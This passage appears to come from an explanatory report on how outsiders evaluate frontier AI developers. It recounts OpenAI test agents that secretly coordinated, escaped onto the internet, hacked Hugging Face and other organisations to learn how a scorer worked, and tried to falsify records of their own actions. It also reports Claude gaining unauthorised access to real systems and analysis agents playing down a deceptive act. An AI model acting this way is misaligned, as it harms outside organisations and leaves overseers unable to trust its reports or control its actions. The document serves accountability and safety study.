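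The grades depend heavily on public documents and companies' answers to a survey, so a company could do well by publishing careful policies that it ignores, or badly because its careful work is private. The institute also campaigns, and organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Elon Musk signed that letter and had earlier given the institute money, but it still gave his company xAI a D.

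### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including an unreleased one, on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages, looked for ways to cheat, got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* reports that they also broke into four other organisations.

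OpenAI was slow to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An internal alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents, and it said so publicly the next day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI later admitted some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

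#### What investigators found inside OpenAI

OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit evaluator, and one from the safety research group Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including unedited reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files to one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

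METR found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, on the assumption that it would check whether they had reached each answer in the intended way. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not switched on that check. News reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the benchmark's answers, but METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded in small ways in about 7% of the records METR evaluated.

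This explanation depends on the agents' reasoning, which outsiders could not have read. Hugging Face could see from its own systems what the attackers had done to it, but it couldn't see why, or that hundreds of agents had been dividing up the work. One agent assigned jobs to others.

#### Whether a competitor could have known

A competitor could hardly have known about the attack while it was happening, because the model that led it was available only inside OpenAI and the evidence was in the records of OpenAI and the victims. Neither the 2025 exchange nor the draft agreement of 2026 covered unreleased models. Musk's plan for rivals to test models before release might not have helped either, since nothing suggests that OpenAI was about to release this one.

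A competitor could have discovered the tendency that led to the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, was also involved, and the UK institute had found cheating in OpenAI's earlier models. But a test that runs agents one at a time will miss what happens when they cooperate, and will make rare behaviour look less important than it is. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. Even if only 0.8% of agents cheated, as in Gray Swan's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, that would be about 80 in every 10,000, and in July the first few agents to cheat recruited many more.

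Anthropic learned of similar incidents involving its own models only after OpenAI's disclosure, when it searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It found a fourth, from January, while assembling records for METR in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a further search of about 481 million records, which found nothing as serious.

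Anthropic had told Claude in these tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. This makes Claude's behaviour easier to excuse than that of the OpenAI agents, which recognised that the attack was outside their task. It doesn't excuse Anthropic's failure to notice the incident for seven months. A competitor with an API key has almost no chance of finding such an incident if the company itself can overlook it in its own records for that long.

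### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has also examined Anthropic's own case that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that their known faults would do little harm, and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It lists several weaknesses in the argument, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

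Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capability, rather than the quality of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

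An evaluator can think the risk is probably low and still find the evidence inadequate. The distinction matters more as models improve, because any argument for low risk that relies on the models' limited ability gets weaker.

METR reached a similar verdict on a different risk, that AI would speed up research so much that safety work could not keep pace. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did not think Anthropic had adequately supported the conclusion of its February report. METR had much more access for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which draws on a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data. This time METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the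 threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

None of Anthropic's competitors has published criticism this specific. Suleyman's essay on model welfare and the statement by the Center for AI Safety, which isn't a competitor, both relied on public documents, so neither could have assessed the examples that Anthropic withheld.

### The weaknesses of outside evaluation

The companies decide how much of this work the public gets to read. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic removed nothing and that its comments led to small edits but didn't change their conclusions. METR negotiated better terms for the November review. Anthropic could redact only unpublished information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something. OpenAI allowed METR only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning,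 so METR had to paraphrase some of it.

Negotiations over later work were harder. Amodei and OpenAI had both recently promised not to edit evaluators' main findings. Yet Reuters, citing two people who knew about the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication until at least 5 October. According to Stan, Anthropic said it lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but keeps a right to approve reports by new ones while they learn how its models work, and OpenAI said it usually removes only secret details and lets evaluators disclose large cuts.

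The companies have reason to be cautious, because an evaluator who works inside one developer could carry its secrets to another. One proposed remedy is to ban evaluators from working at two developers at once. But a ban would make it harder for one person to see the internal records of both OpenAI and Anthropic and compare them, which neither company can do itself.

Evaluators also depend on companies for access, and companies can limit what they investigate. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine, and the scope excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR could not run new tests on the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had blocked access to it. The investigation therefore explains one week well but can't establish how far the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

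METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 of free API credit. It also acknowledged that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that it did not want to discourage others from inviting investigators after an incident. METR says these concerns affected its decisions during drafting and redaction, but that it stands by its conclusions. Rivals that run tests without permission have an advantage here, because they don't need to worry about their next invitation in the same way.

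The records were too long for three people to read, so METR left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. Most of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. One analysis played down a deceptive act partly because other agents had approved it. METR found no sign that the agents doing the analysis were deliberately covering for the others. Still, an outside evaluator that uses a company's own model to judge that company's agents has the same problem as a developer that uses its own model to grade its rivals' models.

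Some critics don't regard METR as independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. The essay quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit.

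The objection about authority is sound, since METR can't stop a release or demand a document. The charge that METR strongly favours Anthropic is harder to accept, because METR has repeatedly found Anthropic's evidence inadequate in published reviews. Readers would find it difficult to detect milder favouritism, such as a gentler tone or an unasked question.

Gray Swan has commercial ties too. It pays for its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and went on to chair the board's safety and security committee. OpenAI's models came first in the cheating test, so these ties are a good reason to want someone else to repeat it, though that is difficult while the questions are private. Gray Swan also published very poor results for Nvidia,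 its partner on 12 new benchmarks, which is some evidence against favouritism.

Evaluators independent of the developers also make mistakes. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, models under test took unauthorised actions on the real internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute had not told the models to stay offline and could not yet say when the models understood that their actions were real.

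*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026) concluded in January that outsiders could not reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims were accurate. METR's later work at OpenAI and Anthropic shows that better access can produce much better evidence, but both companies granted that access voluntarily.

| Kind of evidence | Access | Can others check the result? | Typical gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
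| Agreed tests between rivals | API to released models, with some filters relaxed | Partly, from the published methods and examples | Unreleased models, internal use, companies that don't take part |
| Tests without an agreement | Ordinary API, or downloaded weights | Often, if the tester publishes its scenarios and transcripts | Hidden reasoning, the effect of filters, unpublished results |
| Researchers' criticism | Public products and documents | Yes for a model's answers, seldom for a company's conduct | Safety work that the company did not publish |
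| Accusations from logs | The accuser's own server records | Hardly ever | How the rival used the answers, and how much they helped |
| Executives' claims | Usually public information | The facts they cite, but often not the conclusion | Test results and precise definitions |
| Outside evaluation | Anything from an API to internal records, often at the company's discretion | Yes for public benchmarks, only partly for private questions and redacted reports | Periods and subjects that the company excludes, limited time and staff |
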